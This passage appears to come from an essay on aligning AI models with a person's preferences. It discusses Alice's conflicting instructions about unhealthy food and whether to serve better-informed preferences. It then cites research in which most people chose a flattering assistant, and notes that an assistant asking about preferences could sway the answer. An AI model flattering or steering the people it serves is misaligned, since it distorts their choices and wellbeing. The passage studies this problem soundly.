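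But a person's considered views can conflict too. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant can sometimes aim at what a person would want if she were better informed. This works if Alice changed her mind because she learned something, but not if her values changed, because then neither her earlier self nor her later self is better informed than the other.

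Asking also gives the assistant another chance to influence the answer. In the research on flattering assistants, 54.6% of people chose the flattering one over a neutral or a challenging one. Some of them may have weighed the effects and wanted it anyway. To find out, a developer would have to tell people about the drop in satisfaction with their friends before they chose, then ask them again after some weeks of use. Preferably, someone other than the assistant would do the asking.
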